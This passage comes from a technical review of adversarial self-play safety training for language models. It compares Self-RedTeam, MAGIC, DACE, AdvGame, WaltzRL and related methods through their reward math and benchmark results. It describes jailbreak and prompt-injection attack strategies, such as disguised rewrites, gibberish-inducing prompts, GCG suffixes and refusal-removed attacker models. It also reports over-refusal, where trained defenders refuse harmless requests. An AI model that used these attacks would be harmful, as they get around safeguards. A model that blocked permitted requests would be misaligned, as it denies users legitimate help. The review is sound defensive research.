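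The result would be the same if the attacker were rewarded for fraud but received a larger penalty for asking about it, for instance because such prompts score badly on readability.

The guarantee still holds when the rewards are not exact opposites, as long as every unsafe answer gives the attacker a higher reward than every safe answer does. Suppose the attacker gets a reward of 2 when the defender helps with weapons, 1 when it helps with fraud, and 0 for any safe answer. If the defender would help with fraud, the attacker can guarantee itself a reward of at least 1, so at equilibrium it must be sending some prompts that the defender answers unsafely. But the defender would then gain by refusing those prompts, so the two can't be at equilibrium.

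### MAGIC and the best reply to every prompt

Wen and colleagues use a stricter kind of equilibrium, called subgame-perfect equilibrium. In their game, the attacker sends a prompt, and the defender sees it before answering. At equilibrium, the defender gives its best reply to every possible prompt, even one the attacker would never send.

The defender can always refuse, which scores at least 0, so its best reply to any prompt also scores at least 0. If it chooses at random among several answers, each must be a best reply, because otherwise it could raise its reward by dropping the worse ones. Every answer it might give is therefore safe. This proof covers random answers, where the Self-RedTeam theorem has a gap.

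This proof doesn't depend on the attacker's reward. In the fraud example, refusing is the best reply to a fraud request, whether or not anyone makes one, so a subgame-perfect defender refuses even if the attacker is rewarded only for attacks about weapons. The stronger guarantee therefore doesn't require a zero-sum game in theory, but in practice the defender learns only from the prompts it receives, and the attacker's reward determines those prompts.

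MAGIC's own rewards are nearly zero-sum:

$$R_D=R_{\text{harm}}+R_{\text{ref}},\qquad R_A=-R_D+R_{\text{fmt}}$$

The first two terms work much as in Self-RedTeam, with values of ±1 and ±0.5. R_fmt gives the attacker 0.5 for keeping to the reasoning format and −0.5 otherwise, so the two rewards add up to 0.5 or −0.5 instead of 0. R_fmt is a private term because the format depends only on what the attacker writes. MAGIC therefore has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, although Wen and colleagues describe it as asymmetric.

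MAGIC's training is asymmetric. The attacker and defender are separate models, because Wen and colleagues argue that opposite goals pull a shared model in conflicting directions. Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles, offers some support for this. With Llama 3.1, its attacker refused to write 25% of its attacks, though with Qwen models it almost never refused. MAGIC's attacker also learns from thousands of example rewrites in 20 styles, such as role play, slang and translation, before the game starts. The two models then take turns training.

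On Qwen2.5-7B, MAGIC cut the rate of harmful answers to disguised requests in WildGuardTest, another standard benchmark, from 36.5% to 2.3%, while Self-RedTeam cut it to 25.5%. However, Qwen3Guard judged this test and had also supplied MAGIC's training reward, whereas Self-RedTeam had trained with WildGuard. In a fairer comparison, with GPT-4o as the judge, the rate of harmful answers averaged over plain HarmBench requests and five automated attackers fell from 50% for the original model to 35% for Self-RedTeam and 27% for MAGIC. In a multi-turn test, attackers still succeeded on 85% of their targets against MAGIC.

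Wen and colleagues also removed parts of the method, with these results on the same model:

| Version | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| No attacker, plain harmful requests only | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% | 34.5% |
| Attacker frozen after its first lessons | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% | 23.5% |
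| Base model as attacker, without those lessons | 8.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 28.2% |
| Defender also reasons before answering | 13.6% | 90.0% | 70.0% | 30.8% |
| Full method | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |

XSTest's harmless requests contain words that sound dangerous, as in a question about how to kill a computer process. The full method gave more harmful answers on WildJailbreak than any of the reduced versions, but it refused far fewer harmless requests. The most relevant comparison, with the frozen attacker, suggests that an attacker that keeps learning helped this defender refuse more selectively but did not help it refuse harmful requests more often.

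### Why a defender may refuse everything

Refusing every request is the easiest way to be safe. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, train one model in both roles using only harmful goals. A judge gives each answer a score S from 1, for a refusal or a safe redirection, to 5, for full compliance. The rewards are

$$r_{\text{attack}}=\frac{S-1}{4},\qquad r_{\text{defence}}=\frac{5-S}{4}.$$

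The attacker's and defender's rewards always add up to 1, so the game is strategically equivalent to a zero-sum game. A defender that refuses every request gets the highest possible reward. After this training, each of six kinds of attack succeeded against Qwen2.5-7B at most 3% of the time, but none would have succeeded against a model that refused everything. Attack success rates alone therefore don't show whether a model still answers harmless requests.

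In practice, safety training can make a model stop answering harmless requests. Liu and colleagues tested LLM-LAT, a defence that trains a model against disturbances to its internal activations. It cut Llama 3.1's harmful answers to nearly zero on several benchmarks, but the share of harmless XSTest requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 0.4%.

Self-RedTeam discourages blanket refusal by rewarding the defender for answering harmless requests and the attacker when the defender refuses them. These rewards are not always enough. Without private reasoning, a Llama defender trained by self-play answered only 52.8% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. It answered 85.2% with the reasoning, and 93.6% with both the reasoning and ordinary examples.

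### Paying only the defender for helpfulness

Bullwinkel and colleagues leave the attacker out of the harmless requests. Their attacker works only on harmful goals, and harmless requests reach the defender unaltered from a fixed collection. If A is the judge's score for how fully an answer serves a harmful goal, and H is its score for how helpful an answer to a harmless request is, both from 0 to 1, the defender maximises

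$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\,1-A\,]+\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[\,H\,].$$

A defender that refuses every request gets a reward of 1 + 0 = 1. A defender that keeps A at 0.1 on harmful requests and reaches an H of 0.8 on harmless ones gets 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.7, so learning to tell harmful requests from harmless ones gives a higher reward than refusing everything.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer only with other answers to the same request. On a harmless request, a helpful answer therefore scores higher than a refusal, even if refusals score well on other requests. But if all the answers to a request are refusals with the same score, the model learns nothing from them. The helpfulness reward can stop a helpful model from gradually coming to refuse harmless requests, but it would have trouble correcting one that already refused everything.

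The attacker earns A, plus a reward for writing coherent prompts that keep to the goal and follow an assigned strategy. For single prompts, this second reward depends only on what the attacker writes, and H depends only on what the defender does, because the attacker has no influence on the harmless requests. Both are therefore private terms, so if each side simply maximised the sum of its rewards, this game too would have the same Nash equilibria as a zero-sum one.

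Bullwinkel and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B defenders against attackers of two sizes:

| Defender | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.9% | 23.7% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 22.0% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| Trained with 7B attacker | 31.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
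| Trained with 14B attacker | 21.2% | 1.7% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

Both defenders were safer than Self-RedTeam's, although AdvGame, which uses different rewards, gave fewer harmful answers than either on these two tests. General ability barely changed. The figures for Self-RedTeam come from another paper and should be read with caution, because its XSTest result for the same kind of model is 82.8% here, 90.4% in the MAGIC study and 96.0% in the Self-RedTeam paper.

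The defender trained with the larger attacker began to refuse harmless requests phrased like jailbreaks, but did nearly as well as before on XSTest. This failure would be expected if the attacker isn't rewarded for finding needless refusals. All the disguised requests the defender sees are harmful, so it may learn to refuse any disguised request. Self-RedTeam's attacker also disguises harmless requests, and its defender answered 98.4% of them. But the two methods differ in many other ways, so this result only suggests that training on disguised harmless requests helps.

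The researchers repeated the training three times with each of three components removed. With the full method, the defender gave harmful answers to 21.8% of WildJailbreak requests on average. This rose to 30.4% when they normalised the sum of the rewards instead of each reward separately, and to 32.1% when the attacker started without earlier training. Switching between the two models after every step instead of every ten made little difference. The two larger increases are uncertain because results varied by around 15 percentage points between runs.

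Resisting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so a defender beats an untrained attacker too easily to learn much. Removing a model's safety training isn't enough to make it a good attacker. Against GPT-4.1, a Llama model with its refusals removed succeeded on about 14% of HarmBench goals, while a trained 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 79.5% with a single prompt.

Helpfulness stayed high in all of these runs, but none of them removed H. The closest test is MAGIC's version with only plain harmful requests, which answered about half of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak.

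### When the defender wins too often

Opposed rewards can also leave the attacker with little to learn from once the defender resists nearly every attack. *DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC's attacker on four models it hadn't trained against. After 150 steps of reinforcement learning, 43.9% of its attacks succeeded. After 300 steps, 14.3% did, below the 33.5% for an untrained model.

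Their method adds a reward for variety to MAGIC's:

$$R_A=-R_D+R_{\text{fmt}}+\lambda R_{\text{div}}$$

R_div is high when an attack falls into a rarely used category, where each category pairs one of 12 kinds of harm with one of 10 styles. The weight λ is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0.5 if it fails, so the weighted term depends on the defender's answer and isn't private to the attacker. Unlike MAGIC's game, this one isn't equivalent to a zero-sum game, but a successful attack still gets a higher reward than a failed one in the same category.

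After 300 steps, this attacker succeeded 67.7% of the time on the four unfamiliar models. The defenders also improved. On the HarmBench tests, with GPT-4o as the judge, the Qwen2.5-7B defender gave harmful answers 23% of the time on average, compared with 27% for MAGIC, and the Llama defender did so 9% of the time, compared with 20%. But Yu and colleagues also trained their defender on attacks that had succeeded earlier in training, so the reward for variety may not explain the improvement.

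Another remedy is to train the attacker against several defenders. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI, applied this to prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page, email or file to hijack an AI agent that reads it. In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With many defenders, it learned to probe for each one's weaknesses.

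The attacker's and defender's rewards are usually not exact opposites. The attacker earns a reward for a successful attack that follows the rules, while the defender must resist the attack and finish its original task. An agent that stopped work at the first suspicious email would defeat the attacker but get no reward for the task.

A smaller experiment on conflicting instructions compared attackers that learn during training with frozen ones. Defenders trained against the learning attackers improved fastest and ended up the most robust, even though some of the frozen attackers could test and revise their attacks before submitting them. This is good evidence for letting the attacker learn, but the experiment didn't compare different rewards.

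## Language-model safety training with different rewards: AdvGame

In Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, apart from small extra terms. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that this makes the attacker's task too easy. Their method, AdvGame, gives the attacker a separate reward.

AdvGame's defender should answer harmless requests in full and deflect harmful ones. A deflection engages with the user and offers safe, related information, but withholds what the user asked for. Under the judge model's instructions, a flat refusal is a weak deflection that scores 3 to 5 out of 10, while a constructive redirection scores 8 to 10 and text that is unreadable or ignores the request scores 0 to 2.

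### An attacker that wins with gibberish

Suppose the defender's reward on a harmful request is its deflection score. A zero-sum attacker gains from anything that lowers this score, including a prompt that makes the defender write gibberish. The table uses made-up scores in line with the judge's instructions:

| Defender's answer | Deflection score | Compliance score | Zero-sum attacker's reward | AdvGame attacker's reward |
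|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirects to safe information | 9 | 1 | −9 | 1 |
| Refuses flatly | 4 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| Writes gibberish | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gives the harmful instructions | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The zero-sum attacker gets as much reward for making the defender produce gibberish as for making it give harmful instructions. If confusing the defender is easier than tricking it, the attacker will specialise in confusing prompts, and the defender will get little practice with disguised requests. Paulus and colleagues predict that such training wouldn't come close to an equilibrium or produce a robust defender, but they don't report an experiment that shows this. The problem resembles self-sabotage in cooperative games.

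How serious the problem is depends on how the judge scores answers. Self-RedTeam's judge only labels whether an answer is harmful and whether it is a refusal, so it would presumably treat gibberish as a safe answer that isn't a refusal. On a harmful request, the attacker would then get −0.5, compared with 1.5 for a harmful answer, and on a harmless request it would get its worst result. Self-RedTeam's attacker therefore has little incentive to elicit gibberish.

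Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid the problem while keeping the main rewards opposed. Their attack score is high only if the answer is on topic and either harmful or detailed, so gibberish earns the attacker nothing. The defender's reward on harmful requests is 1 minus this score, so it could earn the full reward by writing nonsense. To prevent one version of this, they give the defender zero if more than 30% of the letters in its answer to an English request are non-Latin. The gibberish argument is therefore a reason not to reward an attacker for every drop in answer quality, but it doesn't rule out all zero-sum rewards.

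### Swapping the two goals

Paulus and colleagues give the attacker the defender's goal for the opposite kind of request. The attacker succeeds by making the defender mistake a harmful request for a harmless one, or the reverse:

| Original request | Defender's goal | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A better deflection | A more compliant answer |
| Harmless | A more compliant answer | A better deflection |
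| Either kind, but the rewrite changes its meaning | None | None, because this rewrite loses to any faithful one |

To see how far this is from a zero-sum game, split the rewards into a part U on which the players disagree and a part C that they share:

$$R_A=U+C,\qquad R_D=-U+C$$

Here C is half the sum of the two rewards. *Reflections and Fragments* (2026), which studies attacks spread over a sequence of messages, uses this kind of split to compare its training rewards with a zero-sum game. Suppose C varies by at most Δ, and neither player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy. In the zero-sum game with only U, neither player could then gain more than ε + Δ, because changing strategy can't change C by more than Δ.

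In the example, C is 5 when the defender redirects the user and 4.5 when it gives harmful instructions. If these were the only possible answers, the game would be almost zero-sum. But C drops to 2 for a flat refusal and to 0 for gibberish, which is bad for both players. AdvGame thus keeps the conflict over harmful information but removes the attacker's reason to prefer gibberish to a deflection.

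The disadvantage is that the attacker no longer looks for prompts that make the defender break down, so a developer who cares about such failures has to find them another way. Paulus and colleagues deliberately limit their method to attacks in readable language, and point out that filters can catch unnatural text.

Wang and colleagues argue instead that zero-sum rewards stabilise training and prevent "degenerate solutions where both objectives improve simultaneously". In AdvGame, both rewards can rise harmlessly when the defender stops writing gibberish. It would be worse if the defender found answers that the judge mistakenly scored highly for both deflection and compliance.

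### One step of training

AdvGame uses separate models for the attacker and the defender. Paulus and colleagues argue that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted can't be a safe defender. A model with safety training may also refuse to attack. For their Llama experiments, they therefore start the attacker from an "abliterated" Llama, a version whose refusal behaviour other developers removed. In the Qwen experiments, the attacker and defender start from the same model.

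For each original request, a training step goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes two versions of the request.
2. The judge checks whether each version keeps the original meaning.
3. The defender writes two answers to each faithful version, without seeing the original request.
4. For each version, the judge picks the answer that better meets the defender's goal.
5. The judge compares the two winning answers by the attacker's goal, which decides the better version.
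6. Both models train on the winners and losers.

Comparing only the winning answers trains the attacker against a slightly better defender than the current one. In a separate test, this also produced a slightly better final defender.

The judge sees both answers at once because language models are better at comparing two answers than at scoring single answers consistently. Inconsistent scores are also easier for the models being trained to exploit.

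### Learning from comparisons

Both models train with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs only to know which of two texts won. Let π be the defender, π_ref the model it started from, and R the unknown reward behind the judge's choices. As in red-teaming with a KL penalty, the best policy gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)e^(R/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

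$$R(y)=\beta\,h(y)+\text{constant},\qquad h(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The constant is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when the judge compares two of them. DPO assumes that the judge prefers y to y′ with probability σ(R(y) − R(y′)), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If y_w is the winner and y_l the loser, the training loss is

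$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w)-h(y_l)]\big)$$

At the start of training, both values of h are zero and the loss is 0.69. Suppose each word in a 200-word winning answer then becomes 10% more likely, while the losing answer stays as likely as before. The difference in h is about 19, and with β = 0.1, the value used in AdvGame, the loss falls to 0.14. The attacker's loss has the same form, with rewritten requests in place of answers.

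AdvGame keeps a running average of each model's parameters and uses the averaged models, rather than the latest versions, to generate the training prompts and answers. The averaged models are also the final product of training. Paulus and colleagues give a decay rate of 0.95, which would normally mean that each update keeps 95% of the old average and adds 5% of the new model. Their formula reverses these weights, but the average would then barely differ from the latest model, which is hard to reconcile with how much averaging helped.

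### An equilibrium for a better-informed defender

Paulus and colleagues state that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium. They argue that, for each prompt, exactly one defender policy maximizes the defender's reward minus its KL penalty, regardless of the attacker's policy. Once the defender's policy is known, the attacker's problem also has a single best solution.

In this argument, the defender's answer can depend on the original request and on whether it was harmful, but the trained defender receives only the rewritten prompt. Paulus and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that the optimal defender needs the original request and that the trained one has to infer it.

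The difference matters when two requests can lead to the same prompt. Suppose one user wants to open the lock on their own shed and another wants to break into a neighbour's. The attacker could rewrite both requests as "I don't have the key to this shed. How can I open the lock?" A defender that knew the original request would help the owner and deflect the burglar, but the real defender sees only the rewritten prompt, so it has to treat them alike.

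Suppose the defender earns 1 for the right choice and 0 for the wrong one. If 30% of these prompts come from the burglar's request, helping earns 0.7 on average and deflecting earns 0.3. If the attacker raises the burglar's share to 60%, deflecting becomes the better choice, so the defender's best answer does depend on the attacker's policy. With finitely many prompts and answers, the real game still has an equilibrium, but the argument doesn't show that it has only one.

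The idealised game also leaves out most of what an attacker gains by disguising a request. If the defender knew the original request, rewording it could help the attacker only through the KL penalty, which pulls the defender towards the answer the original model would have given.

Even the idealised equilibrium doesn't guarantee safety the way the theorems for Self-RedTeam and MAGIC do. With β = 0.1, lowering an unsafe answer's reward by 1 makes it about 22,000 times less likely relative to a safe answer. But under the KL penalty, any answer the original model could have given keeps a nonzero probability. There is also no proof that training reaches the equilibrium.

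### Results on two models

Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on plain harmful and harmless requests from WildJailbreak. For comparison, they used the published Self-RedTeam version of Qwen and trained their own Self-RedTeam version of Llama. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4o. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks that people have used against real chatbots, and the other columns cover disguised requests.

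| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% | 38.6% |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% | 22.0% |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% |
| Llama, original | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 29.7% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 9.8% |
| Llama, AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 2.1% |

AdvGame made Qwen much safer on all four tests and Llama much safer on three. On the fourth, the Llama defender still gave harmful answers to 42.0% of the DAN jailbreak prompts. Three other defences, tested on the closely related Llama 3 8B, kept this figure to 1% or less, so these prompts are not unusually hard to resist.

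The next table shows how useful the models remained. In Arena-Hard, a judge compares the models' answers to difficult user requests.

| Defender | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | MMLU | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 100.0% | 82.4% | 71.8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 98.4% | 82.8% | 71.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 94.4% | 81.2% | 71.8 | 61.3 |
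| Llama, original | 98.8% | 84.4% | 69.3 | 33.6 |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 72.8% | 75.6% | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama, AdvGame | 69.9% | 88.0% | 69.1 | 41.0 |

AdvGame preserved both models' knowledge and improved their Arena-Hard scores. Results on other measures of usefulness were mixed. On AlpacaEval, Qwen's score fell from 29.9 to 27.6, while Llama's rose from 29.9 to 32.8.

The Llama defender refused nearly a third of WildJailbreak's disguised harmless requests, although it did better than the original on XSTest. Paulus and colleagues suggest that the Llama attacker was too weak to disguise harmless requests well, so the defender got little training in recognising them. They note that Self-RedTeam has a similar gap between Qwen and Llama. But that gap is much smaller in Self-RedTeam's own paper, where the Llama defender answered 93.6% of these requests. The Llama version of Self-RedTeam in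 these tables may therefore not represent the method well.

The three other defences for Llama answered even fewer harmless requests, between 11.2% and 68.0% of those in WildJailbreak, and none scored above 22.1 on Arena-Hard. AdvGame's Llama defender is thus more useful than these three, but far more vulnerable to DAN.

Paulus and colleagues also ran attacks that adapt to each defender. Besides PAIR, they used TAP and GCG. TAP explores many revisions of a prompt as branches of a tree, and GCG uses the defender's gradients to find a string, often unreadable, to add to the request. The last column shows the results for AdvGame's own attacker, with ten attempts at each goal.

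| Defender | PAIR | TAP | GCG | AdvGame's attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 45.0% | 48.8% | 61.6% | 55.6% |
| Qwen, Self-RedTeam | 37.2% | 40.3% | 23.4% | 40.9% |
| Qwen, AdvGame | 7.2% | 10.0% | 25.3% | 11.3% |
| Llama, original | 42.5% | 49.0% | 42.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama, Self-RedTeam | 23.7% | 34.5% | 25.3% | 15.9% |
| Llama, AdvGame | 9.1% | 12.8% | 24.4% | 9.7% |

The defenders trained with AdvGame were much harder to break with readable attacks. Against GCG, they did about as well as the Self-RedTeam defenders, which is consistent with training only on natural language. The PAIR and TAP results are better evidence of robustness than the results on fixed prompts, because those attackers could adapt to the new defender's behaviour.

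### What caused the improvement

Paulus and colleagues didn't test a version of AdvGame that differed only in having a zero-sum reward. They did change other parts of the method. The table gives the results for Qwen:

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 61.3 |
| Attacker not trained to succeed | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 61.8 |
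| Judge scores each answer separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% | 56.3 |
| Latest models generate the texts | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% | 60.6 |
| IPO instead of DPO | 4.7% | 7.8% | 13.0% | 64.4 |
| GRPO instead of DPO | 14.9% | 22.3% | 31.7% | 51.5 |

IPO is a related preference method with a squared loss. The GRPO version replaces comparisons with a numerical score for each answer and doesn't use averaged models to generate text.

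In the second row, the attacker was trained only to write its prompts in the right format. It wasn't rewarded for tricking the defender, so the reward swap played no part in its training. The rate of harmful answers still fell from the original model's 31.6% to 5.1% on HarmBench, and from 69.6% to 16.6% on WildJailbreak. Most of the improvement therefore didn't require an attacker trained on swapped rewards. Training the attacker on those rewards roughly halved the remaining failures on WildJailbreak but made almost no difference on HarmBench.

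This comparison doesn't show whether the swap is better than a zero-sum reward. A zero-sum attacker that learned to cause gibberish might have produced a worse defender than the attacker with no incentive did, in which case the swap would have prevented some harm.

The averaged generator made a much bigger difference. Without it, the rate on HarmBench rose from 4.7% to 19.9%, higher than Self-RedTeam's 16.8%. But when Paulus and colleagues added averaging to the GRPO version, its HarmBench rate rose from 14.9% to 33.6%. GRPO is designed to learn from texts by the current model, while DPO copes better with texts by an older one.

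When the judge scored answers one at a time, training rewards were higher but the defender was less safe, which suggests that the models had learned to exploit the judge. A smaller judge model also gave higher rewards, and Paulus and colleagues suspect the same cause.

The comparison between the GRPO version of AdvGame and Self-RedTeam comes closest to testing the reward. On Qwen, AdvGame had lower rates of harmful answers than Self-RedTeam, at 14.9% compared with 16.8% on HarmBench and 22.3% compared with 41.1% on WildJailbreak. On HarmBench's undisguised requests, however, its rate was higher, at 8.4% compared with 3.8%.

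AdvGame and Self-RedTeam differ in more than the attacker's reward. AdvGame also uses separate models, and its judge scores deflection, whereas Self-RedTeam's detects refusals. On Llama, the same GRPO version cut harmful answers to 1.7% on HarmBench and 0.3% on DAN, but it answered only 45.6% of WildJailbreak's harmless requests. With DPO and the same swapped goals, the defender answered 69.9% of the harmless requests but failed on 42.0% of DAN. The choice of algorithm and judging method had a large effect on the balance between safety and usefulness.

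Other methods have made Qwen2.5-7B much safer while staying closer to a zero-sum game. The table gives each study's figures before and after training. DACE (Yu et al.) adds a reward for variety to MAGIC (Wen et al.).

| Method | Attacker's reward | Harmful answers, HarmBench | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, DAN | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
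| AdvGame | Swapped goals | 31.6% → 4.7% | 69.6% → 8.5% | 36.3% → 10.3% | 100.0% → 94.4% |
| MAGIC | Opposed, plus format | 36.3% → 5.5% | 70.1% → 19.8% | 32.7% → 4.3% | 99.2% → 96.8% |
| DACE | Opposed, plus format and variety | 36.3% → 2.4% | 70.1% → 6.8% | 32.7% → 0.6% | 99.2% → 99.4% |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 14B attacker | Opposed, plus prompt quality | 18.8% → 4.7% | 85.9% → 21.2% | 39.3% → 24.0% | 99.2% → 88.8% |

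MAGIC's game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game, and its defender did about as well as AdvGame's on HarmBench, worse on WildJailbreak and better on DAN. Large gains therefore don't require leaving the zero-sum game. Using separate attacker and defender models may be more important, since all four methods in the table do so and Self-RedTeam doesn't.

These figures can't be used to rank the methods. The original model's rate on HarmBench ranges from 18.8% to 36.3% because the studies judged its answers differently. MAGIC and DACE also used the same judge for training and for these tests, which may make them look better than they are, although DACE still outperformed MAGIC when Yu and colleagues tried two other judges. Bullwinkel and colleagues include AdvGame in their comparison, but they copied its published results rather than retraining it.

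DACE is a better example than AdvGame of a non-zero-sum term working as intended. In the last 15 steps of training, DACE's attacks covered 88% of the 120 categories in its scheme, while MAGIC's covered 46%. DACE's reward for variety directly targets this coverage, but its effect on the defender is unclear.

Bullwinkel and colleagues' version of GRPO trained stably with opposed attack rewards, even when they removed parts of the method. The instability that Paulus and colleagues saw in AdvGame's GRPO runs therefore isn't a general feature of training an attacker and a defender together.

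A direct test of the gibberish argument would keep AdvGame's models, judge, loss and averaged generator, and change only the attacker's preference. The attacker would favour whichever prompt led to the answer that scored lower by the defender's own standard. Counting the unreadable answers during training would then show whether the attacker had learned to elicit gibberish.

### Two models that cooperate

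A second model can also help the defender. *The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents WaltzRL, which trains a conversation model and a feedback model to produce safe and useful answers together. Neither model is an attacker; the difficult prompts come from fixed collections of jailbreaks and of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

The conversation model first answers the prompt. The feedback model then reasons in private and decides whether the answer is unsafe, a needless refusal or satisfactory. If it finds a fault, it sends written advice, and the conversation model revises its answer. The experiments allow one round of advice. Both models stay in use after training.

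The conversation model's reward, R_C, is 1 for an answer that is safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The main part of the feedback model's reward is the improvement that follows its advice:

$$L\,\big[R_C(\text{revised answer})-R_C(\text{first answer})\big]$$

L is 1 if the feedback model judged the first answer correctly and 0 if it didn't. The feedback model therefore earns 1 for advice that turns an unsafe answer into a good one, but only if it had identified the fault. Without the factor L, the feedback model became less accurate at spotting faults. It also earns a small reward for using the right format.

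Zhang and colleagues first train only the feedback model, with an extra reward for correct judgements. They then train both models without this reward, because most first answers are good by the end and the feedback model could learn to earn it by calling every answer satisfactory.

Without the extra reward, the feedback model is neither penalised for wrongly criticising a good answer, since L is 0, nor rewarded for correctly leaving one alone, since there is no revision. This may explain why it intervened on 43.1% of prompts in OR-Bench, a test of needless refusals, compared with 29.9% when Zhang and colleagues left out the second stage.

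They used Llama 3.1 8B for both models. In the table, the averages cover three sets of harmful prompts and two sets of harmless ones:

| Method | Harmful answers, WildJailbreak | Harmful answers, average | Needless refusals, OR-Bench | Needless refusals, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.0% | 26.5% | 45.3% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 16.0% | 9.0% | 48.7% | 29.8% |
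| One model, trained on the same reward | 13.2% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 8.6% |
| Two models, no training | 19.4% | 13.4% | 18.3% | 12.7% |
| Only the feedback model trained | 8.1% | 5.1% | 22.4% | 14.2% |
| WaltzRL | 4.6% | 3.7% | 9.9% | 7.6% |

The safety filter blocks any answer it classifies as unsafe, which prevents harm but increases refusals. WaltzRL reduced both harm and refusals, because the feedback model can also flag a refusal as unnecessary. Detailed advice seems to matter, since the conversation model still refused 28.2% of the OR-Bench requests when the researchers replaced that advice with a standard sentence based on the correct judgement of the first answer.

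The comparison with a single trained model is the most informative because both setups use the same reward for answers. Adding a trained feedback model cut harmful answers on WildJailbreak from 13.2% to 4.6% and slightly reduced needless refusals. Part of this gain may come from revising answers, which the single model couldn't do. The overhead in ordinary use is modest, since the feedback model intervened on only 6.7% of general requests in AlpacaEval. General ability hardly changed, although the training data included no ordinary requests.

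WaltzRL's results aren't directly comparable with AdvGame's, because the original Llama model gave harmful answers to 39.0% of WildJailbreak prompts in one study and 58.6% in the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that their system is harder to attack because a jailbreak has to get past both models, but they tested it only on fixed prompts, not against an attacker that could adapt to the pair.
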